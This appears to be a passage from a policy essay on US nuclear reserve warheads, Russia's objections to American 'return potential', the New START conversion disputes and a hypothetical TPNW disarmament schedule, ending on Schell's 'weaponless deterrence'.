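The schedule below is one way to do it. The treaty fixes only the opening steps, the deadline and the safeguards at the end.

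| Period | Warheads | Pits | Laboratories and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Crews move the 1,770 deployed warheads into storage, and the government submits its plan | Production of new pits stops | Weapons design stops, as does the supply of fresh tritium for warheads |
| Year 2 | Inspectors check the inventory, and members approve the plan | Inspectors count the pits already in storage | The government lists every weapons-related site and proposes to close or convert it |
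| Years 3 to 5 | Pantex dismantles 630 a year, leaving about 3,150 | Workers start to deform pits so that they no longer fit a warhead | The design laboratories convert to civilian work |
| Years 6 to 9 | Dismantlement continues, leaving about 630 | Deformed pits accumulate under monitoring | The plants that made warhead parts close or convert |
| Year 10 | Pantex dismantles the last warhead | Workers deform the last pit | Pantex itself closes or converts |
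| Next 18 months | None remain | The plutonium comes under IAEA safeguards | The government makes its final declaration |

Joining would at first increase the number of warheads in storage. Taking the deployed warheads off their missiles would raise the stored stockpile of the United States from 1,930 to 3,700. This would meet the treaty's requirement to remove them from operational status, but it would destroy none of them and would leave the country with a larger hedge than it has now. The United States could keep much of that hedge for years, since the treaty doesn't prescribe the order in which a state destroys its weapons. If Pantex began with the retired warheads and the least useful types, the country would still have about 1,900 of its best warheads at the end of year seven, roughly as many as its present reserve.

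Stopping the tritium supply would make the warheads awaiting elimination steadily less reliable, and so less useful as a hedge. Article 4 does not require a state to stop servicing these warheads, but an authority could ask it to.

Pantex would be among the last sites to close because it dismantles the warheads, and it would have to work much faster than it does today. Its output in the 1990s shows that dismantling 630 warheads a year is physically possible, but at the 2023 rate the work would take 73 years. Even with the full five-year extension, Pantex would have to dismantle about 390 a year.

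### Objections from the nuclear-armed states

The nuclear-armed states have mostly rejected the treaty outright instead of arguing over Article 4. When it was adopted in 2017, Britain, France and the United States announced that they did not intend ever to join. In 2018 all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states said jointly that the treaty would not eliminate a single weapon. It has not eliminated any so far, mainly because these states refuse to join.

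Supporters reply that the treaty can work without its opponents' signatures. In their 2022 declaration, members set out to stigmatise nuclear weapons and build a "robust global peremptory norm" against them, a rule that binds every state whether or not it has agreed. Such norms take decades to form, so five years is too short to judge the strategy, but there is little sign yet that it is working. Members also complained in the declaration that no nuclear-armed state was taking serious steps to rely less on its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, which is hopeful about the long run, acknowledged that Russian threats had made some countries keener on a nuclear ally's protection.

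The lack of verification rules is a better objection. A government would have to accept a binding duty to disarm before it knew who would inspect its bunkers or what would count as a converted laboratory. Members say the gap is deliberate. Their 2022 action plan describes Article 4 as a substantial undertaking that needs careful preparation, and treats an authority as something to develop over time with scientific advice. This is reasonable, because inspection rules for warheads are hard to write without help from a state that has them. An armed state would also have some say over the details, since it would negotiate its own plan. But states without nuclear weapons would vote on the result, and the joining state would already be legally bound. By contrast, the American and Soviet negotiators of the INF Treaty settled their inspection rules before either side had to destroy anything.

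Critics also point out that members can leave. Article 17 lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Supporters can answer that the NPT requires only three months' notice under a similar clause, and that a state at war when the twelve months end stays bound until the war is over. A government that wanted the bomb badly enough would probably ignore that rule. Withdrawal would matter more early in disarmament. In the third year of the American schedule above, the United States would still have more than 4,000 intact warheads and could become a nuclear power again within the notice period. After the tenth year, it would first have to rebuild its factories.

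Each state has its own deadline for eliminating its weapons under the TPNW. If the United States joined and Russia did not, Washington would have to destroy its reserve while Russia kept its whole stockpile. The two governments could avoid this by joining on the same day. Article 8 also allows members to negotiate extra protocols on elimination, which could tie one country's schedule to another's. Nobody has drafted such a protocol, and without one, an American president would have to give up the reserve warheads kept as insurance before knowing what Russia would do.

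## The United States case for keeping reserve warheads

The United States has had a declared policy of keeping reserve warheads since September 1994, when President Clinton approved the first review of nuclear forces after the Cold War. The United States and Russia had signed START II, which would have limited each side to 3,500 long-range warheads, but neither had ratified it (it never came into force), and Russia's democratic reforms looked fragile. Defense Secretary William Perry said America should lead in reducing nuclear weapons while keeping a "hedge against the reversal of reform in Russia" (Carey, 1994, *U.S. Adopting New Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a report for the US Information Agency).

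Officials called the policy "lead but hedge" in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995). They did not consider Russia hostile, but they thought it could become hostile much faster than the United States could respond with new weapons, since no new American weapons were in development. A takeover by "arch-conservatives" in Moscow, they wrote, "could restore the strategic nuclear threat to the United States literally overnight". So they wanted a force that could carry more warheads than START II allowed. The Navy would keep 14 submarines whose Trident missiles carried fewer warheads than they had room for, and the Air Force would keep about 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each. The Department of Defense (1994) labelled the extra capacity an "Upload Reconstitution Hedge" on a slide from the review. The Los Angeles Times (1994) explained that Washington could speed up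 its cuts or recall warheads from reserve, depending on what happened in Russia.

The reserve was large from the start. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that tracked nuclear forces, calculated in 1994 that the government might keep 3,200 warheads in inactive reserve, almost as many as the 3,400 strategic warheads it planned to keep in service.

### How the justification changed

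By 2002 the Bush administration no longer expected a nuclear confrontation with Russia. This removed most of the original reason for the hedge, but the administration kept the reserve and renamed it the "responsive force". Leaked excerpts from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2002) describe different roles for the deployed force and the reserve. Deployed warheads were for known threats, such as a North Korean attack on South Korea, and for sudden shocks, such as a coup in a nuclear-armed state. Stored warheads were for dangers that took longer to develop, such as a new hostile coalition, and would let a president add to the deployed force "in proportion to the severity of an evolving crisis". They would also replace deployed warheads that became unreliable.

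Because a threat that developed slowly would leave time to respond, the planners accepted that some of the reserve might take months or even years to redeploy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nuclear Posture Review* (2002) noted that many of the warheads removed from missiles and bombers would go into this reserve. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review Implementation Plan* (2003) required the Navy and Air Force to keep the warheads and equipment they would need for uploading, and set time limits for doing it.

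The Obama administration promised in 2010 to keep the "smallest possible nuclear stockpile" that would still deter enemies, reassure allies and "hedge against technical or geopolitical surprise" (quoted on the New Paradigms Forum website). It planned to leave only one warhead on each land-based missile. But it wanted to keep the ability to "upload" stored weapons, according to a summary by the Asan Institute, a South Korean research group.

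In its 2018 nuclear review, the first Trump administration made hedging against an uncertain future one of four formal roles for nuclear weapons. Robert Soofer, who had worked on nuclear policy in that administration's Pentagon, later defended the idea with the analyst Matthew Costlow. In *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (2022), they argued that the ability to upload reserve warheads can itself deter, which makes the hedge more than a passive response to events.

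The Biden administration dropped hedging from its list of roles for nuclear weapons in 2022, but it kept the reserve. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) still called for a nuclear complex that could manage "geopolitical, technological, operational, and programmatic risks". Programmatic risk is the danger that a new missile, submarine or warhead arrives late, a serious concern while the country is replacing all of its delivery systems. The report also warned that facing Russia, China and North Korea together might require a change in the size of the force. As the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes, the report did not order an increase in deployed warheads. It also gave no rule for the size of the reserve.

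There has been no full posture review since. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told Congress in March 2026 that officials were "actually thinking about a nuclear strategy" instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The clearest recent official statement about the reserve came in February, just after New START expired. *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*, a digest of commentary, quotes an American statement that the country's "non-deployed nuclear capacity" could address the new security environment "if directed by the President". The 1994 planners had kept the reserve in case relations with Russia collapsed, but by 2026 officials were considering whether to use it.

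### Sizing the two hedges

A technical hedge covers a fault in America's own weapons, and a geopolitical hedge covers a change in another country's behaviour. In 2013 the Obama administration decided that the technical hedge should cover the failure of any one type of warhead or delivery vehicle at a time. Replacements would come from the same leg of the force (land-based missiles, submarines or bombers) where possible. Planners can therefore work out how many spares they need from the number of warheads of each type that the United States deploys.

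The geopolitical hedge has no such starting point. Planners have to guess how far a rival might build up and how many more American warheads that would call for. The number of empty places on missiles and bombers sets an upper limit, but planners can't work out from it how many warheads they need.

The 2013 guidance sized the reserve for technical failure only. The Department of Defense said that a reserve "sized and ready to address these technical risks" would also let the country upload more weapons if the world became more dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* interprets this to mean that the reserve needed only one category of warheads instead of two, but calls the wording a little unclear.

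If 700 deployed warheads share a design, the United States needs 700 stored warheads of other designs to cover the failure of that design. If the design never fails but relations with Russia collapse, the country can load those same 700 stored warheads alongside the ones already deployed, provided it has room for them. Its submarines have plenty of room. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists 981 warheads on 220 deployed Trident missiles in September 2022, an average of between four and five each, and a Trident can carry at least eight.

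But one warhead can't do both jobs at once. If the United States deployed most of its reserve in response to Russia or China, it would have little left to replace a faulty warhead type. The 2013 approach makes sense if technical failures and political crises are both rare and brief. However, bad relations between nuclear powers can last for decades, so a fault is more likely to turn up while the reserve is already in use.

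### A fault in a submarine warhead

Trident missiles carry two main warhead designs, the W76 and the more powerful W88. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that submarines carry roughly 970 warheads in total. The government doesn't publish how many of each design are deployed or stored, so this example uses an assumed split of 700 W76s and 270 W88s. In it, technicians find a fault in the W76.

If a fault were found in deployed W76 warheads, the United States would first need to know how far it extended. If it came from one bad batch of components, the country could replace the parts or swap the affected warheads for stored W76s. If it lay in the design, the stored W76s would be no more reliable than the deployed ones, and neither would the W76-2, a low-yield version of the same warhead. The country would then need 700 warheads of other types.

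| Replacement | Where it would go | Number in this example | Warheads still to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored W88s | The same Trident missiles | 100 | 600 |
| Stored W78s | Minuteman III missiles | 400 | 200 |
| Stored bombs and cruise missiles | Bombers | 200 | 0 |

The W88s are the best replacement because they go on the same missiles, but there are few of them because the United States cut production short at the end of the Cold War, as the 1994 review recorded. The next source is the land-based W78. A Minuteman III can carry three W78s but only one of the newer W87s. If half of the 400 deployed Minuteman missiles carry one W78 each, those 200 missiles have room for 400 more. The bombers would have to make up the rest.

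Replacing submarine warheads with reserve warheads on bombers and land-based missiles would restore the number of warheads but leave a weaker force. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, whereas silos are in known places and bombers must take off before an attack arrives. It would also be slow. In 2002, planners thought they could bring bombs out of storage in days or weeks, but they thought adding warheads to one squadron of land-based missiles could take up to a year.

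A fault in the W88 would be easier to handle. The Navy would need 270 stored W76s, which fit the same missiles. In 2002 the Department expected to move more than 700 W76s into the inactive stockpile just by taking four submarines out of nuclear service. The main drawback would be less explosive power against hardened targets such as missile silos.

To replace either type of submarine warhead completely with the other, the Navy would need 700 stored W88s in case the W76 failed and 270 stored W76s in case the W88 failed. That makes 970, the same number it has deployed, and the total would be the same for any other split between the two types. Land-based missiles also have two warhead types, so fully covering their 400 deployed warheads would take another 400 in storage. A full technical hedge within each leg would therefore need about 1,370 stored warheads for 1,370 deployed ones. The United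 States has too few W88s to meet this standard for the W76, but the calculation helps explain why a hedge against technical faults can require a reserve nearly as large as the deployed force.

### Storing warheads in place of making them

A country with a working warhead factory could keep fewer spares and replace a faulty type with new warheads. The United States lost that option when it stopped making plutonium pits in quantity in 1989. Planners wrote in 2002 that the country could not "build and certify plutonium pits, certain secondary components, or complete warheads". They expected to need at least seven or eight years to recover the ability to make a complete secondary, the second stage of a warhead.

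Repairs would also take time. John Gordon, then head of the NNSA, told Congress in 2002 that his goal was to be able to fix a "relatively major" problem within a year and to begin making new components within about three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Responsive Force*. A completely new warhead would take about five years to develop. At the time, the weapons complex could refurbish or dismantle about 350 warheads a year. Repairing the 700 faulty W76s in the example would therefore take all of its capacity for two years, and stored warheads would have to replace them in the meantime.

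In *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2008), the defense and energy secretaries wrote that the United States kept its large reserve "in the absence of a production capability for new warheads", and noted that Russia could still manufacture significant quantities of warheads every year. A government that can't replace its warheads has good reason to be careful about destroying them. This is probably the strongest part of the American case, because it doesn't depend on any prediction about Russia or China.

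It also suggests a way to shrink the reserve. The two secretaries wanted to build a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would be easier to make, less sensitive to ageing, and possible to certify without a nuclear test. They wrote that once enough were in service, the country could retire many of the warheads it was keeping "as a hedge against reliability problems". Congress refused to fund the programme, and the Obama administration ended it in 2009.

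The Obama administration then tried a different approach, called "3+2". It wanted three warhead designs for missiles and two for aircraft. Each missile design would fit both land-based and submarine-launched missiles, so a stored warhead could serve as a spare for either.

Using three interchangeable warhead types could reduce the reserve. If the 1,370 deployed missile warheads were divided equally among them, there would be about 457 of each. If one type failed, stored warheads of the other two would have to replace those 457. Storing about 228 of each of the three types would be enough, or roughly 685 in all, half of the 1,370 that the separate legs would need with the present four types.

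The saving comes entirely from making the warheads interchangeable. Having fewer types increases the need for spares, because more of the force depends on each one. With only two shared types, the failure of one would disable half of all missile warheads, and a full hedge would again take 1,370 spares. A fault in a shared design would also affect submarine and land-based missiles together, so neither leg could fully back up the other.

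The United States has not built any of the three interchangeable warheads, so the plan did not shrink the reserve. By 2019 the NNSA was working instead on the W87-1, which is only for land-based missiles.

### Objections and official replies

Critics argue that the reserve is larger than the United States needs to guard against technical failure. The estimated 1,930 warheads now in storage exceed even the 1,370 needed to fully hedge the missile force, a standard that the United States doesn't meet. After the 2013 guidance, the Arms Control Association asked whether the new approach was merely cosmetic. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* complained, under the heading "Hedging Against Hedging", that the country would still keep a large reserve.

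In July 2010, General Kevin Chilton, then commander of US nuclear forces, gave the official defense of the arsenal's size. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* quotes his testimony that the arsenal was "exactly what is needed today to provide the deterrent", with enough warheads in storage to cover both technical failures and geopolitical change. A reserve sized for both is harder to justify now, because the Defense Department said in 2013 that one sized for technical failure alone would cover both.

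The apparent excess includes several hundred stored warheads due to retire before 2030, as well as bomber weapons and spares of the same type as the deployed warheads, which the 1,370 figure leaves out. The reserve may well be a few hundred warheads larger than the 2013 standard requires, but nobody outside the government can show this without knowing how many warheads of each type are in storage.

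Another objection is that a whole warhead type is very unlikely to fail. The directors of the weapons laboratories assess every type each year, and the United States has kept its warheads in service since 1992 without an explosive test. If a fault affected only a tenth of the W76s in the example, 70 spares would be enough. The secretaries replied in 2008 that repeated refurbishment takes warheads further from the designs that the laboratories tested, which can reduce confidence in them. That is a reasonable concern, though the secretaries also had an interest in stressing doubts about the old warheads because they were trying to persuade Congress to pay for a replacement. Planning for the worst case, the failure of an entire type, is easier to justify for the W76 than for other warheads because so much of the submarine force would depend on it.

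Critics also say that governments rarely cut a reserve once they have justified it. The 2008 paper revived the language of "lead and hedge", but Kristensen, in *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era "Lead and Hedge" Strategy*, saw little sign of the "leading". The objection is wrong, because the United States reserve has shrunk by about 60 percent since 2002, when the Arms Control Association reported that it held an estimated 5,000 warheads, half of them active and half inactive.

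The objection is stronger when applied to the size of the reserve relative to the deployed force. The inactive reserve planned in 1994 was nearly as large as the planned strategic force, and today's reserve is slightly larger than the deployed force, though the categories differ and the comparison is rough. Over the same period, officials justified the reserve by the danger of a reversal in Russia, then by possible hostile coalitions, then by technical and geopolitical surprise, and most recently by several nuclear rivals at once. These shifts partly reflect a changing world, but they also mean that no single improvement, such as better relations with Russia, has been enough to make the reserve unnecessary.

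In 2008 the US government said it could shrink the reserve once the country had a "truly responsive nuclear infrastructure". It has been trying to restore its production complex for more than two decades, but it never set a date or a level of output at which it would retire the stored warheads.

The size of the reserve also depends on how many warheads the United States wants to deploy. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) attributes the high number mainly to "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. Colby, who is leading the Pentagon's current nuclear strategy review, reportedly wants to give that requirement less weight. If he succeeds and the United States deploys fewer warheads as a result, it will need fewer spares to cover a technical failure. The geopolitical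 hedge might not shrink, since a president who deployed fewer warheads might want more in storage in case the decision proved a mistake.

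## Russia's objection to American "return potential", and Russia's own reserve

Russian officials call the American hedge *vozvratny potentsial*, or "return potential". The term covers both the warheads in storage and the empty places on missiles and bombers, since neither is much use without the other.

Russian officials object that a limit on deployed warheads doesn't restrict how many each side could add if the treaty ended, and they believe the United States could add more than Russia. Suppose two countries each deploy 1,500 warheads under a treaty. One has room for 1,200 more on its missiles and keeps 1,200 in storage, while the other has room for 400 and stores 400. They are equal while the treaty lasts. If it ends, the first can go to 2,700 and the second only to 1,900, without building new missiles. The first country therefore gave up less by signing and has less to fear from the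 treaty's collapse, which also helps it in any later negotiation.

A treaty could deal with this by making both sides destroy the warheads they remove, or the slots that held them. A missile's warheads sit on a platform with a fixed number of slots. The platform on Russia's largest missile, the SS-18, has 14 slots in two tiers of seven, and Kristensen and colleagues think the missile carries up to ten warheads, with decoys in the other slots. If a crew removes five warheads, their slots remain. Fitting a smaller platform would remove the slots too, so Russia would have to build another large platform to reverse the cut. Scrapping the whole missile and its launcher would make the cut even harder to reverse.

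Russia has mostly asked for limits on missiles, launchers and bombers, which satellites can check. This fits its general dislike of intrusive inspections.

### From START I to New START

START I came closest to what Russia wanted. It counted a launcher's warheads until the owner eliminated the launcher by agreed procedures, even if the launcher was already out of service. In July 2008 the United States had 5,951 warheads under these rules, according to *Russia clarifies its position* (2009), a post by the independent analyst Pavel Podvig on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. By early 2009 it had about 2,200 under the American definition of "operationally deployed". Some of the gap came from launchers already out of service, but much of it was return potential, which START I counted and the Moscow Treaty did not.

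In *The Process of Nuclear Arms Reduction and Control in Russian-American Relations*, a Russian-language study from a Moscow research centre, Diakov, Miasnikov and Sokov (2006) called START I the most successful agreement of its kind. They credited it with making reductions irreversible and complained that the Moscow Treaty did not. They used "irreversible" more narrowly than most NPT members do, because START I did not require its parties to destroy warheads.

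START II would have allowed only one warhead on each land-based missile. The United States openly planned to keep the empty warhead positions on its Minuteman IIIs as a hedge, and Russia accepted this. Russia's parliament ratified the treaty in 2000 on conditions that concerned missile defence, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty limiting such defences. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia accepted significant disparities in both START II and the Moscow Treaty, and argues that numerical parity has rarely decided Russian arms control policy. Russia's objection to return potential may be sincere, but it has signed treaties that did little to limit it.

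Russia raised the subject again before the New START talks. In *Russian Foreign Minister Lavrov speech to the CD, Geneva, 7 March 2009*, Sergey Lavrov listed six measures needed for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. One was "to ensure that states do not possess a 'nuclear upload potential'". He also read out a message from President Dmitry Medvedev, who wanted the new treaty to limit delivery vehicles as well as warheads. When a reader asked Podvig how Moscow would respond if Washington unilaterally cut its deployed force to 1,000 warheads, he replied that Russia could always point to American upload potential and would be right to count it.

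New START gave Russia part of what it asked for. The PIR Center (2021), a Moscow research group, calls the limit on deployed and non-deployed launchers a major accomplishment of the Russian delegation because it "limited the breakout potential". Without that limit, a country could have kept hundreds of spare silos and submarine tubes ready for more missiles. The treaty also counted conventional warheads on long-range missiles, so neither side could deploy extra missiles as conventional weapons and later switch them to nuclear ones.

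But the treaty did not count empty places on missiles, so the United States could legally keep room to add warheads. A second paper from the PIR Center (2021) noted that the American plan of 2010 allowed for up to 420 single-warhead Minuteman IIIs, with hundreds more warheads "ready for rapid upload". There was even more room at sea, where the Tridents deployed in September 2022 had nearly 780 empty places, assuming eight warheads per missile.

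### The 56 launchers and 41 bombers

New START let each side remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 Trident II launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers this way. In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia announced that it had met them but could not confirm the American conversions.

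Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018) gives Podvig's account of the American conversions. On each of the 14 Trident submarines, crews had converted four tubes by removing the gas generators, which push the missile out, and bolting the covers shut. The tubes themselves were intact. Podvig did not have details for the bombers, but he guessed that the main change was to the socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft. An inspector can see that a socket is missing but cannot as easily verify that the equipment behind it is gone.

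Russia objected that crews could undo this work by refitting a gas generator and unbolting a cover, after which the tube could hold a missile again. On this view, the tubes were still launchers, and the treaty counted launchers even when they were empty.

Russia also disputed four missile silos that the United States used for training. Washington had declared them under START I as "silo training launchers", but it now called them "training silos" and left them out because they could not launch a missile. Caspian Institute's *What is behind the new US proposals of control over the strategic* sets out how these produced the Russian total:

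| Excluded by the United States | Number |
|---|---|
| Trident II launch tubes | 56 |
| B-52H bombers | 41 |
| Training silos | 4 |
| Total | 101 |

The treaty's limit was 800 launchers and bombers. According to *The New START Treaty*, a guide from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, Washington declared exactly 800 in September 2022. By Moscow's count, it therefore had 901.

Podvig also reports that Washington did not deny it could reverse the conversion of the tubes. It replied that New START never required irreversible conversion, and that Russia could use its inspection rights to check that the tubes remained disabled while the treaty was in force.

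At first Podvig thought that Russia "probably has a point". The treaty required each side to convert its weapons in a way that the other could confirm, and he suggested that the Americans pour concrete into the tubes. He softened this view after a reader pointed him to the treaty's protocol, which allowed either side to use any of several methods to convert a submarine tube, including removing the gas generator or making the tube too short or narrow for a missile. If a conversion was ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it, but the treaty had no provision for a demonstration that failed to convince the other side. He largely agreed with Washington about the training silos.

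The American case on the tubes seems stronger as a reading of the treaty. Russia was also partly responsible for the loose wording. Podvig understood that the negotiators left out stricter procedures partly because Moscow had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they agreed to disagree, but never issued one. In 2021 the Russian Foreign Ministry was still complaining of the "unilateral exclusion" of the tubes and bombers, according to Space War's *Russia publishes nuclear arms numbers, accuses US of misleading data*.

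Washington's reply was vulnerable because it depended on the treaty. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never properly resumed. The Insider, an independent Russian-language outlet, says Russia was blocking American attempts at inspection by 2022, while Sputnik blames closed airspace and the refusal of visas to Russian inspectors. Russia then suspended its participation in 2023, which made its own complaint harder to settle. *New START's Uncertain Future*, a brief from the Deep Cuts group of American, German and Russian specialists, noted that a return to full implementation would have let Russia pursue the issue. Since February 2026 Moscow has had no right to inspect the tubes.

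The treaty's end has also supported Moscow's view of the bombers. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force is prepared, if ordered, to restore nuclear capability to the 30 of its 76 B-52Hs that can currently carry only conventional weapons. Russia's figure of 41 presumably includes some aircraft in long-term storage. Russian officials had expected this. *Russia assumes US will continue nuclear escalation, to plan accordingly* (2024), from the state news agency TASS, reports that a journalist asked Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov whether reconverting the bombers could end any talks on a new treaty. He answered, "Let's wait and see".

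Even so, the disputed tubes were a fairly small part of American return potential. At eight warheads per missile, the 56 tubes could add 448 warheads, but only if the Navy had 56 spare missiles. The Tridents already deployed had room for far more, and Russia had accepted this spare room when it signed New START. Podvig told a reader in 2018 that the dispute didn't matter much militarily because the United States had "a sizable upload potential with or without these converted tubes".

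### Gatilov's statement of July 2026

Five months after New START expired, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, said the treaty had not been extended because the United States wanted to use its return potential, or hedge. His remarks appear in *Гатилов* (2026), a report in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that relayed the state news agency RIA Novosti. Gatilov acknowledged that Washington had not announced an increase in its warheads, but said it had confirmed that it was ready to use its "so-called return potential" promptly and to refit some of its aircraft for nuclear weapons.

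Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) also reported his remarks in English, but translated the Russian term as "breakaway nuclear capability", which hides the link to a complaint Russia has made for years. In this version Gatilov also accused the United States of claiming a "free hand" and brought up the "unlawful exclusion of several dozen delivery platforms", meaning the tubes and bombers.

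Gatilov was right about American readiness, as the US statement of February 2026 about using "non-deployed nuclear capacity" and the Air Force's comments on its B-52s show. His explanation for the treaty's end is much less certain. The two governments had used the treaty's only permitted extension in 2021, so the offer Washington rejected in 2026 was President Vladimir Putin's proposal to keep to the limits informally for another year. Kristensen and colleagues report that Christopher Yeaw, the American official who rejected it, called New START a "bad deal", and The Insider says that the Trump administration hoped for a wider agreement that included China. Keeping the option of uploading warheads may have been one of several motives.

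### Russia's own room for more warheads

Russia has return potential too. Kristensen and colleagues say it could add warheads to existing delivery systems and increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. They also believe Russia reduced the number of warheads on its SS-18s to meet New START's limit, the same method Moscow objects to when the United States uses it.

The 60 percent figure comes from a 2023 calculation and may now be too high. Russia deploys 1,796 warheads today, so a 60 percent increase would take almost 1,080 more. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has only 810 strategic warheads in storage, enough for an increase of about 45 percent. The empty places on American Tridents could hold nearly as many warheads as Russia's entire strategic reserve. Deep Cuts' *After the New START Treaty* (2025) calls the Russian potential "similar if somewhat lesser", which seems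 about right.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's 324 land-based missiles carry about 892 warheads and have room for 1,092 in total, which leaves 200 empty places. That figure depends heavily on the most common missile, the Yars, which they assume can carry three warheads. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear policy specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, cites Western estimates in The Insider that it can carry up to six. Russia has about 207 Yars missiles, so if the higher estimate is correct, they have room for roughly 620 more warheads than Kristensen and colleagues assume. Russia's land-based missiles would then have about four times as many empty places.

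Grajewski calculates that Russia would add more than 500 warheads by putting two extra on each of half its deployed missiles. She thinks Moscow is more likely to do this than to build many new missiles, because it needs no new launchers and would be easy to hide without inspections. It might provoke the United States into uploading its own warheads.

American critics suspect that Russia has already started to upload its forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish research group, argues that Russia could have used the lack of inspections since March 2020 to do so, and that it may have "thousands more nuclear weapons" than most Western analysts estimate. It cites a State Department finding that Russia had probably exceeded New START's limits more than once.

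The official evidence points to a much smaller excess. Kristensen and colleagues report that in January 2025 the State Department said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. Russia could have hidden a few dozen extra warheads on its missiles, but if its arsenal were thousands of warheads larger, US Strategic Command's estimate of 4,600 would be badly wrong.

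### Production as another kind of hedge

Russia can also make new warheads. Grajewski writes that its plants in Sarov, Snezhinsk, Lesnoy and Trekhgorny produce several hundred a year and could produce more. She concludes that warhead output limits the United States but not Russia. Russia's stockpile has barely grown, so most of the new warheads presumably replace old ones.

Because Russia can replace a faulty type with new warheads, it needs fewer spares than the United States. In a political crisis, however, producing warheads is a slower hedge than keeping them in storage. At an assumed rate of 300 extra warheads a year, Russia would need more than six years to make as many as the 1,930 that the United States already has in storage. But production could continue after a reserve had run out. Russia's main difficulty would be finding missiles for the new warheads once it had filled the empty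 places on its existing missiles. Grajewski describes shortages of precision machine tools, navigation electronics and skilled workers, made worse by sanctions and the war in Ukraine. Russia planned to bring the Sarmat, the replacement for the SS-18, into service in 2018, but had not done so by March 2026.

The American complaint is that Moscow objects to the kind of hedge Washington relies on but says little about its own. In 2008, the US defense and energy secretaries drew attention to Russia's production lines. If both countries had destroyed their stored strategic warheads, as Lavrov proposed in 2009, Russia could have replaced its 810 in less than three years at a rate of 300 a year. The United States would first have had to restore its ability to make plutonium pits in quantity.

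This complaint is fair, but stored warheads are more threatening than the capacity to build new ones because they already exist. New warheads take years to accumulate, which gives a rival time to notice and respond. A treaty that dealt with both would have to limit production as well as storage, and inspectors would have to check the Russian plants. In the New START talks, Russia would not even accept the inspections needed to count the weapons at its bomber bases.

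## The ability to rebuild as a substitute for weapons

A country that could make warheads quickly enough might not need to keep any. The American journalist Jonathan Schell based a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Critics had complained that his previous book, *The Fate of the Earth*, described nuclear war but offered no way to get rid of the weapons, as the historian Martin Sherwin recalls in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*.

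People can't forget how to build nuclear weapons. This is usually an argument against abolishing them, because somebody could always cheat. Schell thought the same knowledge could keep a disarmed world safe. If one state built a bomb, its rivals could build their own, so cheating would gain it little. A reader who defended Schell's book in The New York Review of Books wrote that the weapons could "still fulfill their deterrent function without actually being in existence". Schell also wanted to delay any nuclear attack. The Peace Calendar's review explained that taking warheads off their launchers delays annihilation by the time it takes to put them back, and taking the warheads apart extends the delay to the time it takes to rebuild them.

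Schell called his plan "weaponless deterrence". *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Carnegie Endowment analysts Perkovich and Acton, explains that each former nuclear power would keep fissile material, trained workers and factories ready to produce weapons within weeks. It calls a slower version, which would take months, a "surge capability". The security analyst Michael Mazarr took up the idea in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995). A virtual arsenal has no assembled weapons, and the owner's known ability to rebuild them deters others from cheating.

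Governments might agree to disarm more readily if they kept the ability to rebuild. In 2007 Christopher Ford, then an American non-proliferation envoy, said that this ability would have to help deter "breakout", a rapid move beyond agreed limits. He now dismisses irreversible disarmament as a fiction. Perkovich and Acton expect democracies to insist on keeping the ability to rebuild, because an opposition party could easily attack a government for giving up its last warheads with no quick way to replace them. South Africa dismantled its arsenal in secret, so its government did not face such attacks during the process.

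### What has to be true for it to work

The argument depends on four premises:

- Rival states can rebuild in about the same time.
- Their rebuilding sites would survive an attack.
- Each side would notice the other cheating early enough to respond.
- A state would gain little by finishing first.

Rebuilding times would be hard to equalise. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence, argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that whether a country "has the bomb" is a question of how many weapons it could produce by what date. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it does not really have one but could have one tomorrow.

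The United States and Russia would rebuild on very different schedules. If a treaty let both keep their plutonium pits, the United States could reassemble warheads at Pantex. If it made them destroy the pits, Russia's working production lines would put it far ahead. The political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out in 2008 that rivals would also have to consider each other's civil nuclear plants.

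Hidden material could make any declared schedule wrong. Schelling noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he expected every "responsible" government to keep some back. Glaser cited an estimate that states know their own past production only to within about 5 percent at best. For the United States and Russia in the mid-1990s, that margin was enough material for about 5,000 weapons.

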